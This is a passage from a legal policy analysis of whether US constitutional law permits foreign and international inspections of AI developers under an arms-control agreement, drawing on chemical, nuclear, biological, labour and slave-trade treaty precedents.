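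The big cloud companies have also designed services in which they cannot read what their customers are computing. A government that wanted the content would have to make the companies write code to give it access. Lu argues that this would be compelled speech and would violate the First Amendment. That argument is less secure than her argument about searches, because courts have not agreed on how far the First Amendment protects code.

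Remote monitoring under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would collect both kinds of information. Measuring a data centre's electricity use gives objective figures. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city searched its residents' homes when its meters recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city was running a utility and not looking for crime. Companies have less privacy in a data centre than people have at home, so courts would probably allow power readings there too. Rerunning a company's training workload requires its code and data, so under Lu's distinction it would need a judge's approval or the company's consent.

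If monitoring software flags a suspicious training run, it is unclear whether an official needs a warrant to open files that no human has read. Lu reports that appeals courts have split over the equivalent question for companies' scans of customers' files for child abuse images. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that the official had gone further than the company's own search, while the Fifth and Sixth disagreed. California is in the Ninth Circuit, so an automated alert there would be a reason to apply for a warrant but would not replace one.

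### Paying for access

Even when a search is lawful, the government may have to compensate the owner if it amounts to a taking under the Fifth Amendment. The leading decision on entry is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organisers visit farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. A strawberry grower sued, and the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the state had taken the grower's right to keep people out, even though the access was only part-time.

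Justice Stephen Breyer objected that the ruling threatened ordinary government inspections of food, workplaces and much else. Chief Justice John Roberts answered with three exceptions:

| Exception | Likely effect on AI inspections |
|---|---|
| An isolated trespass, outside any granted right of access | Little help, since a treaty would grant the right |
| An entry that property law has always allowed, including a reasonable official search | Covers an American official with a warrant; uncertain for foreigners who come along |
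| Access in exchange for a government benefit, such as a licence | Strong if Congress licenses frontier training |

Under the second exception, a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law is not a taking because, Roberts wrote, owners never had a right to exclude an official conducting a reasonable search. A warrant therefore protects the government against claims under both the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. But the tradition he relied on concerns a country's own officials. A company could argue that American owners never lost the right to exclude agents of a foreign state, and no court has considered the point.

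The third exception requires that the inspection relate closely to the purpose of the licence and that the licence confer a real benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. Permission to train a model with 10²⁶ operations looks more like a licence to sell a hazardous pesticide, while permission to run experiments on eight chips looks more like permission to sell raisins.

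Stationing inspectors permanently at a site is harder to defend than sending them on visits. The California organisers could spend at most 360 hours a year on a farm, while an inspector working 40 hours a week at a data centre would spend 2,080 hours there. Cameras and sensors bolted to the building might count as a taking however small they are, because the Court held in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982) that even a cable company's box on a landlord's roof was one. Nuclear plants must give resident inspectors free office space, but they accept this duty with their operating licences.

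The Fifth Amendment does not forbid such inspections if the government pays compensation, so a claim under *Cedar Point* would rarely stop one. Compensation for a three-day visit might be little more than fair rent for the space and the cost of the disruption, though the secrets inside could be worth far more.

### Source code, research plans and model weights

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides, and it objected when the agency planned to publish the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court's decision depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so the government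 would owe compensation if it broke that guarantee. From 1978, companies had notice in the law that the agency could use and disclose their data, so Monsanto had no claim over data it then chose to submit in return for the right to sell.

Congress could give AI developers a similar warning by announcing that anyone who trains a frontier model must show specified records to inspectors. Companies would then have weaker claims for secrets created after the announcement, but much stronger protection for secrets they developed earlier, when they could reasonably expect privacy. The warning also works only if the company gets something in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. The judges were not persuaded that permission to keep selling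 a legal product was a fair exchange for the secret.

The risk varies with what the inspector sees:

| Material | If inspectors read it on the company's machines | If a copy leaves the building |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | They may remember a method but not thousands of lines | A rival can reuse the code, so the loss is large |
| Research plans | A page may give away the main idea, so the loss comes at once | The copy adds little |
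| Model weights | The numbers mean almost nothing to a reader | The holder has the model, so the loss may be total |

Rules against copying protect model weights much better than they protect research plans. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which is too much for anyone to memorise, and software can check the weights without showing them to anyone. A researcher's plan for next year's training method may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation. The practical safeguard for plans is to limit who reads them, perhaps by having an American official check them first and answer the inspectors' specific questions. Managed access of this kind would also help the government in court, because the inspectors would have learned only what the treaty covered.

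If the agreement required a company to hand over the weights themselves, the government would have difficulty avoiding liability. Under *Monsanto*, the power to exclude others is the core of a trade secret, and an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it usually loses the property right. The company could not enforce a Chinese promise of secrecy in an American court. Compensation would depend on what a buyer would have paid for exclusive control of the model, which could be billions of dollars for a leading developer. A developer that had already published its weights would have no trade secret claim to them.

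### Whom the owner could sue

Suing an inspector who misuses a trade secret is usually the owner's worst option. Treaties normally give inspectors immunity so that host countries cannot harass them through the courts. According to Yoo, a 1997 Senate bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention appeared to make international inspectors liable for unlawfully disclosing confidential information. A similar provision in an AI statute would help only if the treaty allowed it and the inspector had assets within an American court's reach.

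Suing the inspector's employer is not much easier. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act lets people sue foreign states for some wrongs committed in the United States, but it excludes claims that challenge an official's policy choices, and courts require the whole wrong to have occurred in the United States. A claim against a state whose inspector memorised a plan in San Francisco and passed it on in Beijing would probably not qualify. International organisations once claimed absolute immunity, but in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) the Supreme Court held that the general statute on their immunity gives them only the protection that foreign governments have. A treaty can still give a particular organisation broader immunity.

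A developer has a better chance suing American officials before an inspection than after it, because a court can order them not to enter without a warrant, but damages are hard to win from them personally once they have entered. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper near the Canadian border sue a border agent for damages over an alleged Fourth Amendment violation, and made clear that it would almost never allow new suits of this kind. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for the wrongs of its own employees, but not for those of foreign inspectors.

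That leaves a claim for compensation against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* offers some support, since the Supreme Court held that the company in that case could seek compensation in the predecessor to the Court of Federal Claims even though its loss arose from an international agreement. The government pays such judgments from a permanent fund, so a successful company would not have to wait for Congress to appropriate the money.

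The company would still have to show that the United States, rather than a foreign body, took its property. In *Erosion Victims of Lake Superior Regulation v. United States* (1987), shoreline owners blamed high water on the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian treaty body. The federal appeals court rejected their claim because the commission's decisions were not those of the US government. A developer has a stronger case if American officials forced it to admit the inspector, but the government could argue that it authorised only a visit and that the inspector broke the rules by stealing the secret.

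Congress can close this gap by accepting liability in the statute for whatever inspectors take or leak, as it did for chemical inspections in 1998. The Treasury would then pay for a foreign inspector's theft, which would give the president a financial reason to send an escort who could prevent it.

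## Inspection by international agencies: chemical plants and nuclear sites

In the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, Congress accepted liability for what inspectors take or leak. The act is also Congress's most detailed attempt to reconcile foreign inspections with the Constitution. The treaty it implements bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. The treaty's standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, sends staff into private factories because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be turned into weapons in a step or two. Yoo cites an estimate that a 1,600-square-foot laboratory could make a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year.

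### The Senate's conditions

The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds. It attached 28 conditions, several of which address constitutional objections. Condition 12 states that nothing in the treaty requires or authorises action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States" (Congressional Record, 1997). Most of this restates *Reid v. Covert*, but the quoted phrase also excludes the OPCW from interpreting the Constitution. Condition 6 requires every formal amendment to the treaty to go back to the Senate, but it does not cover changes to the lists of controlled chemicals, which treaty members can make by a quicker procedure.

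Condition 28, quoted by Wingfield and Coyne, required the president to certify, before the United States joined, that the government would obtain a warrant whenever a site owner refused an inspection. Condition 18 bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. In a message to the Senate, President Bill Clinton promised to carry out all 28 conditions, without prejudice to his constitutional powers (The White House, *To the Senate of the United States*, 1997).

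The senators disagreed most openly about the inspectors' nationality. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, wanted the United States to refuse anyone from "terrorist states like Iran" as a matter of policy. The treaty already lets each member reject individual inspectors when the OPCW proposes its list. In remarks published on GovInfo, an opponent of a blanket ban compared this right to a lawyer's power to strike a prospective juror without giving a reason. The ban was condition 31 of the 33 under debate, and the Senate dropped it along with the four others that lacked general agreement.

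### A routine inspection, from declaration to final report

A hypothetical private plant in Ohio makes 50 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the danger they pose. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin, Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also accept inspections.

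A chemical company first declares its production to the Commerce Department, and the US government passes the declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. The company's duty to declare comes from an act of Congress and the department's regulations, which answers the objection that a treaty cannot by itself impose duties on private firms. The regulations date from 30 December 1999, 32 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and the OPCW could not inspect the American chemical industry until May 2000. In the meantime, the United States was failing to meet its obligations to other members, but the companies were breaking no American law.

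The OPCW's Technical Secretariat chooses which Schedule 2 plants to inspect based on the risk that the chemical and the site pose. It chooses Schedule 3 plants and plants that make other organic chemicals at random, usually by computer, with weight for an even geographical spread and for what it knows about each site. Both methods answer the objection that the searches are arbitrary, because a judge can check whether the Secretariat followed them.

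The treaty gives the US government at least 48 hours' warning before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 plant. Under the 1998 act, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the State Department must authorise every inspection. It must also send the owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that, so the Ohio company would normally have about 42 hours to prepare. The notice gives the reason for choosing the plant and the inspectors' names. Because the notice comes from an American authority, the company cannot easily complain that a foreign body has given it an order. However, the act lists no grounds for refusing a properly chosen site, so the department's approval may be close to automatic.

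The president can object to individual inspectors, which partly answers the complaint that nobody accountable to Americans chose them. The act tells him to give great weight to any reasonable belief that an inspector has taken part in terrorism, has committed what would be a felony in the United States, or would endanger national security or the country's economic well-being. No court may review his objection. An AI statute could copy this clause almost unchanged, since inspectors from a commercial rival would raise the economic concern directly.

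Inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant. Under the U.S. Code, the owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". If that happens, a 1999 executive order makes the Commerce Department responsible for obtaining a warrant. The owner normally takes no part in the hearing. The government must show, among other things, that the treaty is in force, that the plant has a duty to report, that the Secretariat followed the treaty's selection rules, and what the inspectors intend to search. If it does, the judge "shall promptly issue" an administrative warrant. This procedure satisfies the rule in *Camara* and *Barlow's* without relying on the exception for closely regulated industries in *Burger*.

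The affidavit must also show that the plant has had no more than one routine inspection that year. For Schedule 3 and other organic plants, the visit must not take the national total for the year above 20. These limits match those in the treaty itself, which allows two visits a year to a site and 20 a year to a country's plants in those two groups.

Wilfully refusing an authorised inspection is a separate offence, and the 1998 act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The two rules are consistent if an inspection without consent becomes authorised only when a judge issues the warrant. On that reading, the Ohio company could turn the inspectors away on Monday without penalty, but would break the law if it blocked them on Tuesday after the Commerce Department returned with a warrant.

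Federal employees accompany the inspectors, and one of them must be an FBI agent. The act bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator from joining them. This addresses Congress's serious concern that domestic regulators could take advantage of a treaty inspection to search a company themselves. The FBI requirement weakens this protection, since it puts a criminal investigator inside a plant whose owner may have agreed only to a routine visit.

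The use of escorts is also a response to Yoo's appointments argument, but the act does not guarantee that the escorts will include an inferior officer, which Wingfield and Coyne rely on. Under the U.S. Code, the escorts are "employees of the Federal Government", and none of them has to be an officer. The members of the Secretariat's team are the people who "may inspect", so the escorts' role is closer to accompanying the inspectors than to directing them.

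An inspection of a Schedule 2 plant can last up to 96 hours. The United States and the OPCW conclude a facility agreement listing the equipment, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine, unless the plant and the Secretariat agree that none is needed. The owner can help prepare the agreement and may usually watch the negotiations. Signing it does not waive the right to refuse entry later.

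Unless a warrant or facility agreement sets other limits, inspectors may look at anything on the premises that bears on compliance. The act excludes financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the treaty requires their inspection. In a chemical plant, this exclusion protects trade secrets without hindering inspectors much, because they mostly want to know what is in the tanks and how much there is. At an AI developer, the research data might be the only evidence of a banned training method.

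The inspectors may take samples, but the owner decides whether his own staff or the inspectors collect them. The State Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1999), issued on the same day as the Commerce regulations, sets rules for sampling and record-keeping. No sample may leave the country. This ban addresses the fear that a foreign laboratory would reverse-engineer a product. Wingfield and Coyne point out that inspectors can identify a banned chemical on site anyway.

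Within a day of finishing, the inspection team gives its preliminary findings to American officials and the plant's managers. It then has ten days to write a factual report. The US government may comment on the report, and the Commerce Department lets the company submit its own remarks first. The Director-General receives the final version within 30 days of the inspection. The report can embarrass the United States, but it imposes no fine on the company and settles no question of American law, which answers the objection to foreign courts judging Americans. A prosecutor who wanted to punish the company would have to prove the case in federal court.

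### When a secret leaks

The 1998 act gives an injured company much more than the general law would. The company can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for property that an inspector took, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity. Once the company produces enough evidence that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took its proprietary information without authority, the government must disprove the claim. The court considers the value of the information, whether others could already get it, and whether the same technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. The last factor would suit AI well, since an owner may first learn of a theft when a rival's model starts to use the same method.

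The company must give the State Department a year's notice before filing a claim, and the department uses that time to seek redress through diplomacy. This delay may be tolerable for a pesticide formula, but a stolen AI method might be out of date or in general use before the company could file.

The act also authorises companies to sue foreign nationals and firms that acquire or use property through an inspector's wrongdoing, and lets the Attorney General seek repayment from a foreign government that directed the inspector. If the United States has had to pay for an inspector's acts, the inspector faces sanctions for at least ten years, including a freeze on property under US jurisdiction. A country that knowingly encouraged a leak faces at least five years of sanctions on arms sales, aid and export licences, although the president may waive them for national security. Condition 16 adds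 pressure on the OPCW, whose Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from suit.

The act also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose connected with the treaty, in return for a federal contract or other benefit. This keeps the government from using such benefits to press chemical companies into consenting to inspections. The clause would matter more if Congress reused the act for AI, because it would rule out one of the government's better arguments under *Cedar Point*, that a developer accepts inspections in exchange for a licence to train large models.

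### A challenge inspection

Suppose another member accuses the Ohio company of making mustard gas in an undeclared warehouse. Any member may demand a challenge inspection, and Yoo notes that the treaty does not limit the number of these inspections. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement instead requires its council to agree by consensus before an inspection begins.

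The treaty sets the timetable from the moment the team lands:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before landing | The OPCW tells the US government which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after landing | US officials start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours | The government brings the team to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours | The team gets inside |
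| Up to 84 hours after that | The team inspects, unless both sides agree to extend the visit |

The United States could therefore take five days from first notice to entry without breaking the timetable, which leaves time to go to a judge. A company would have difficulty moving a production line out in that time while officials recorded the trucks. For AI research, a five-day delay would make inspection useless, since someone could delete the files within minutes. The exit checks would also work poorly, because inspectors may examine departing vehicles but not people or their private cars, and a model's weights fit on a memory card.

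If the warehouse owner refuses entry, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the chemical weapons law, and describe the place and things it wants to search. It gives the judge the requesting country's evidence along with any of its own. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, describes this rule as a compromise that Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms forced on the Clinton administration, and says that the OPCW's inspectors obtain the warrant. But under the act the US government applies for it, which is safer because an American official then answers for the search.

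The Constitution probably did not require Congress to use the standard for police searches, since a judge might have granted an administrative warrant on a well-supported foreign complaint. Congress chose that standard anyway, perhaps because making chemical weapons is a serious crime and the search would look for proof of it. This makes the treaty harder to enforce, because a foreign government may withhold its intelligence rather than show it to an American court. The Senate insisted on the same secrecy for the United States, since condition 5 allows officials to share American intelligence with the OPCW only after removing everything that could reveal its sources. If other countries are equally careful, an American judge may have little evidence to consider.

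If a judge refused a warrant, the treaty's clause on constitutional obligations would apply. Yoo found its meaning unclear. The clause requires the inspected country to allow "the greatest degree of access" after taking account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. A country that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. These provisions suggest that the refusal would not automatically put the United States in breach of the treaty, but that it would have to offer alternatives, such as shipping records, interviews with willing staff or air samples from outside the fence. The other members could still conclude that it was hiding something.

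Even with a warrant, the government may use managed access, a set of techniques that British officials developed for intrusive inspections. The treaty's list includes covering equipment, removing papers from offices, limiting chemical tests to whether listed substances are present, and letting inspectors pick a share of the buildings at random. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that advises American sites, recommends planning the inspectors' route to avoid sensitive rooms, or shutting down a process before they arrive. The treaty also lists logging off computers, but inspectors at an AI laboratory would be there to examine the computers. Drafters would therefore need different techniques, such as software that searches the logs and reports only whether a run exceeded the limit.

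Wingfield and Coyne observe that the treaty does not forbid misleading inspectors about matters unrelated to chemical weapons. A company that cannot hide a trade secret could, for instance, add false clues to it. This might fool an industrial spy in a factory, but an AI developer would be reckless to try it, because an inspector who found one set of invented training records would have reason to doubt all the others.

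### The record since 2000

The OPCW has listed only about 5,000 declared industrial sites worldwide, so the 1993 estimate by Congress's technology office of more than 10,000 inspectable American sites was far too high. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out roughly 240 industrial inspections a year worldwide. Two groups of American plants share an annual limit of 20 inspections, so they can have had at most about 540 between 2000 and 2026. The real total is certainly lower because the OPCW cut its programme sharply in 2020. A reasonable estimate for American industrial inspections is a few hundred.

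No published account seems to describe the Commerce Department seeking a court warrant to admit the inspectors, and no reported decision has tested the act's inspection rules. Wingfield and Coyne thought companies agreed to routine visits partly because refusing would look suspicious and partly because the government could return with a more invasive search. A chemical company also has fairly little to lose from one short visit limited to its production. Frontier developers would face broader inspections by a more direct competitor, so the chemical industry's cooperation is weak evidence that they would consent.

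No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the criminal warrant, the strongest constitutional safeguard in the 1998 act, has never been tested. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violating the treaty, and the Senate's condition 13 tells the president to seek a challenge inspection when a violation threatens national security. Governments may fear that a search that finds nothing would clear the accused country, or that a request would provoke a retaliatory one. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory and did not demand entry to a Russian site.

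### Whether the American exemptions weakened the treaty

The 1998 act also lets the president deny any request to inspect an American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security, a power the treaty does not contain. Supporters of arms control objected while Congress was still at work. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accused Congress of foolishly undercutting an American achievement by watering down the verification rules. The treaty gives an inspected country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who used this power would put the United States in breach unless the constitutional clause covered the case. Any other government could claim the same right. Arms-control specialists later reported that India had written a similar exemption into its law.

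Critics made a similar complaint about requiring samples to stay in the United States. When on-site analysis is inconclusive, the OPCW uses laboratories in several countries so that no member has to trust the accused country's chemists. If samples taken in the United States could not leave, an American laboratory would decide whether an American company was innocent, and Russia could demand the same rule for its own samples.

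Defenders replied that the conditions helped to win over senators who feared for trade secrets and constitutional rights. The treaty passed with only seven votes to spare, and without the conditions the United States might have stayed outside it and had no right to inspect anyone. The president is also supposed to use his power consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, and there is no public record of a president using it. Inspectors bring their own instruments and can usually test samples for listed chemicals on site.

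The reply is stronger on samples than on the president's power to refuse inspections. On-site testing gives inspectors most of what they need, but they learn nothing if the president keeps them out. The power also adds little protection, because the treaty already lets a country use managed access for national security. Its main value was probably in winning votes. An AI agreement would need the same two-thirds of the Senate, and senators would very likely ask for the same power. China would then want it too, and each side could end up inspecting only the laboratories that the other was willing to show.

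### Nuclear sites: an exemption inside the agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires these inspections only for countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and others had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American firms were exempt. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to accept inspections at American civilian sites as well. The resulting voluntary-offer agreement came into force in December 1980.

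Under this agreement, the US government gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, excluding any with direct significance for national security, and may remove a facility later. The list has included about 300 facilities. The agency chooses which to inspect, and it has inspected only a few at a time because its budget is limited and it has little to learn from checking a country that openly has nuclear weapons. One of the inspected facilities is a government store of surplus plutonium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

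International inspection of nuclear sites raises only mild constitutional problems. Private reactors and fuel plants operate under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules require licence holders to admit IAEA inspectors. These companies have been under close federal supervision since the industry began, and they accept inspection in exchange for a valuable licence, which frontier AI developers do not have.

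Under its agreements with countries that had no nuclear weapons, the IAEA mostly inspected sites that those countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. To close this gap, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires countries to report related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and lets inspectors visit the places involved, generally on 24 hours' notice. The United States signed its version in 1998. The Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed an implementing act in 2006, and the protocol came into force in January 2009.

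Some companies covered by the protocol hold no nuclear licence, so Congress borrowed heavily from the chemical act when it wrote the implementing act. The government must ask for the owner's consent and, if the owner refuses, may seek an administrative warrant. An American official accompanies the inspectors at all times. The implementing act departs from the chemical act when inspectors already at a nuclear site ask to see another building there, which the protocol lets them do on two hours' notice or less. In that case it allows entry with neither consent nor a warrant, but only so far as the Fourth Amendment permits. Congress avoided deciding whether such entries are lawful and left the risk to whoever orders one. The government has a good argument under *Burger* for entering a licensed nuclear site this way, but after *Patel* it would probably lose if it tried the same at an AI laboratory.

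Congress also adopted the nationality rule that the Senate had rejected for chemical inspectors. It bars citizens of any country that the State Department designates as a sponsor of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out inspections under the protocol. Few foreign governments had reason to protest, because the IAEA can send someone else. But a ban on Chinese inspectors would defeat the purpose of an agreement with China.

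The protocol's most important difference from the chemical treaty is its national security exclusion. The United States applies the protocol except where it would give the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to places and information connected with them. The United States decides what the exclusion covers and may use managed access for the rest. Because the IAEA agreed to the exclusion, the United States can lawfully refuse access on this ground under both the agreement and domestic law. The president's power to refuse chemical inspections, by contrast, exists only in an American statute.

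Other countries could tolerate such a wide exclusion because inspections in the United States mattered as a gesture of fairness, not as proof that it had no bomb. An AI agreement would use inspections there to verify American compliance. The companies with the most capable models are also the most likely to do classified work, so the same exclusion might remove the sites that China most wanted to check. Drafters could instead define the exclusion by activity, so that inspectors could examine a laboratory's large training runs but not its military contracts.

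The first leak under the protocol came from the US government. In 2009 the Government Printing Office accidentally published a 266-page draft of the American declaration, marked "highly confidential", which described hundreds of civilian nuclear sites. Officials said it contained no classified information. But the leak suggests that a host government would also need to protect its own copies of an AI company's reports, and that the duty to compensate should not be limited to leaks by foreigners.

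### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text that provided for declarations of relevant laboratories, a limited number of visits to randomly chosen sites, and investigations of suspected breaches. The host country would have received ample notice of the visits and decided how much to show.

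On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, telling the other members that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and a conference of the treaty's members broke up without agreement.

American drug companies had opposed random visits throughout the negotiations. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, argued that a company's choice of microbes, growth conditions and equipment layout could reveal years of work to a competitor. It accepted that inspectors might need to investigate a specific, well-founded suspicion, but saw no benefit in visiting legitimate firms at random. Unlike a sample of a bulk chemical, a sample of a living microbe may contain the whole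 product and can reproduce. In that respect, a drug company's cultures resemble an AI developer's weights.

It is unclear how far the industry determined the result. Supporters of the protocol blamed industry lobbying, and what Mahley said about business information matches the industry's concerns. But the Bush administration distrusted multilateral arms control in general, and the government had its own secrets in its biodefence programme. Mahley's two arguments were also in tension, because negotiators had weakened the visits largely to satisfy countries and companies worried about secrecy, and the United States then cited that weakness as a reason to refuse them.

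Wingfield and Coyne, writing a year after the anthrax letters of 2001, thought that the constitutional objections could be overcome. Critics had argued that drug and biotechnology firms did not belong to a closely regulated industry, that foreign inspectors would hold federal power without an appointment, and that companies would have no remedy if inspectors with immunity stole from them. Wingfield and Coyne proposed applying the safeguards from chemical inspections, including the warrants, the escorts, the ban on exporting samples and the threat to OPCW funding. They also recommended tests that show only whether a banned organism is present and leave nothing for an inspector to take away. No government has revived the draft protocol, so the argument has remained theoretical. The episode suggests that an industry's objections can defeat an inspection agreement before any judge considers them,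 and AI developers have at least as much influence in Washington as drug makers had in 2001.

### The labour panels

More recently, the United States wrote protection for its own workplaces into the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020. The agreement's "rapid response" mechanism lets the United States complain that a particular factory in Mexico is denying its workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. If the governments cannot settle the complaint, a panel of three labour experts may ask the Mexican government for permission to visit the factory. Mexico can refuse, but the panel may then decide the case without a visit. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or impose penalties on its exports.

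Mexico can formally bring the same complaint against an American factory, but a footnote limits such complaints to rights that workers already hold under an "enforced order" of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles unfair treatment of unions. The board's orders generally become enforceable only when a federal appeals court backs them. So before a panel can consider an American workplace, a US agency must have ruled against the employer, who will usually also have had a chance to argue the case before American judges. This avoids almost every constitutional objection, because the foreign or mixed body never makes the first finding against an American company.

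It also leaves the panels very little to do in the United States. The United States has used the mechanism against Mexican workplaces more than 30 times since 2021, including car plants, mines and call centres. Most cases ended with an agreed plan to correct the problem, and only a few went to a panel. There appears to have been no case against an American workplace. Mexico accepted the imbalance because it wanted to keep its access to the American market.

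The panel cannot force its way into a Mexican employer's facility, but a company that refuses entry risks losing sales across the border. An AI agreement could work similarly if a developer that refused inspectors lost access to foreign customers or imported chips, and an American court would find it harder to call that a search. China would be unlikely to accept the footnote, however, because it would limit inspectors to American companies that the US government had already found in violation.

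## Inspection by a foreign state: ships, missile plants, exporters and drug factories

Two countries that sign a bilateral arms control treaty nearly always inspect each other directly. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the two states' own officials 95% of the time, while nearly half of the multilateral ones used an international institution. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, Chinese officials would therefore probably inspect American sites themselves. The United States has argued about inspections by foreign officials since 1818, when the dispute was over ships.

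### Foreign officers aboard American ships

Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807 and then pressed other countries to help the Royal Navy suppress the rest of the trade. Its 1817 and 1818 treaties with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands let each side's warships stop and search the other's merchant ships for slaves. Mixed courts, with judges from both countries, sat in ports such as Freetown and Havana and decided whether to confiscate a captured ship and free the people aboard. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, counts more than 600 cases and almost 80,000 people freed between 1817 and 1871.

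Britain invited the United States to join in 1818, and Secretary of State John Quincy Adams refused. He objected to the searches because the Royal Navy had stopped American ships to seize sailors, which had helped cause the War of 1812. When a British envoy asked him in 1822 whether he could imagine a worse evil than the slave trade, he said that letting foreign officers search American ships in peacetime would be worse.

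Adams objected to the courts on constitutional grounds. Article III gives the judicial power to the Supreme Court and to lower courts that Congress creates, and Congress can impeach their judges. Adams doubted that the United States could join a court whose foreign judges Congress could not impeach and whose rulings on American law nobody could appeal. Kontorovich's *The constitutionality of international courts* quotes another American objection, that a court with power to try the guilty also decides the fate of the innocent.

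In 1824, American and British negotiators agreed on a treaty that addressed the objection to foreign trials but not the objection to foreign searches. Each navy could search the other's ships, but a captured ship would be sent home for trial in its own country's courts. More than two-thirds of the senators voting approved the treaty with changes, which included removing the waters off America from the area it covered. Britain rejected the changed text. Most senators were evidently willing to accept some foreign searches at sea if American courts tried the captured American ships.

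President Abraham Lincoln's government accepted both searches and courts in an 1862 treaty with Britain. The treaty let specially authorised warships search merchant ships in defined waters off Africa and Cuba, and created mixed courts in New York, Sierra Leone and the Cape of Good Hope. The Senate approved it unanimously. By then most senators from the slave states had left, and the government badly wanted Britain to stay out of the Civil War. The courts never heard a case, and the two countries abolished them in 1870.

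Eugene Kontorovich regards the earlier refusals as a forgotten precedent. American statesmen who had lived through the founding thought the Constitution barred the country from joining such courts, and he concludes that it would also bar the country from joining the International Criminal Court. In a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he described a second refusal nearly a century later. Governments meeting at The Hague in 1907 had proposed a court for disputes over ships captured in war. American officials objected to a foreign court hearing appeals from the Supreme Court, so a 1910 protocol would have let the owner claim compensation from the United States instead, but the court never opened.

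Martinez (2011), in *International Courts and the U.S. Constitution*, re-examined this history in reply. The United States did join the mixed courts, 44 years after Adams raised his doubts, and this is the main difficulty for Kontorovich. The earlier refusals were also motivated by anger at British searches and the interests of slaveholders, so it is hard to tell how much the constitutional arguments mattered. And as Martinez notes in *Slave Trade on Trial*, the slave-trade courts had only civil jurisdiction. They could take a ship but could not imprison its crew, so they are a poor comparison for a criminal court. On the other hand, the treaty is weak evidence that the mixed courts were lawful, because it was made in wartime and its courts never sat.

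The 1824 compromise is the more useful precedent for AI. A Chinese inspector who examines a laboratory and reports to an American prosecutor resembles the boarding officer, whose role troubled senators less than the foreign judge's. But the boarding officer boarded ships at sea, where the owner had none of the protection that American law gives to a building.

### Fishing boats today

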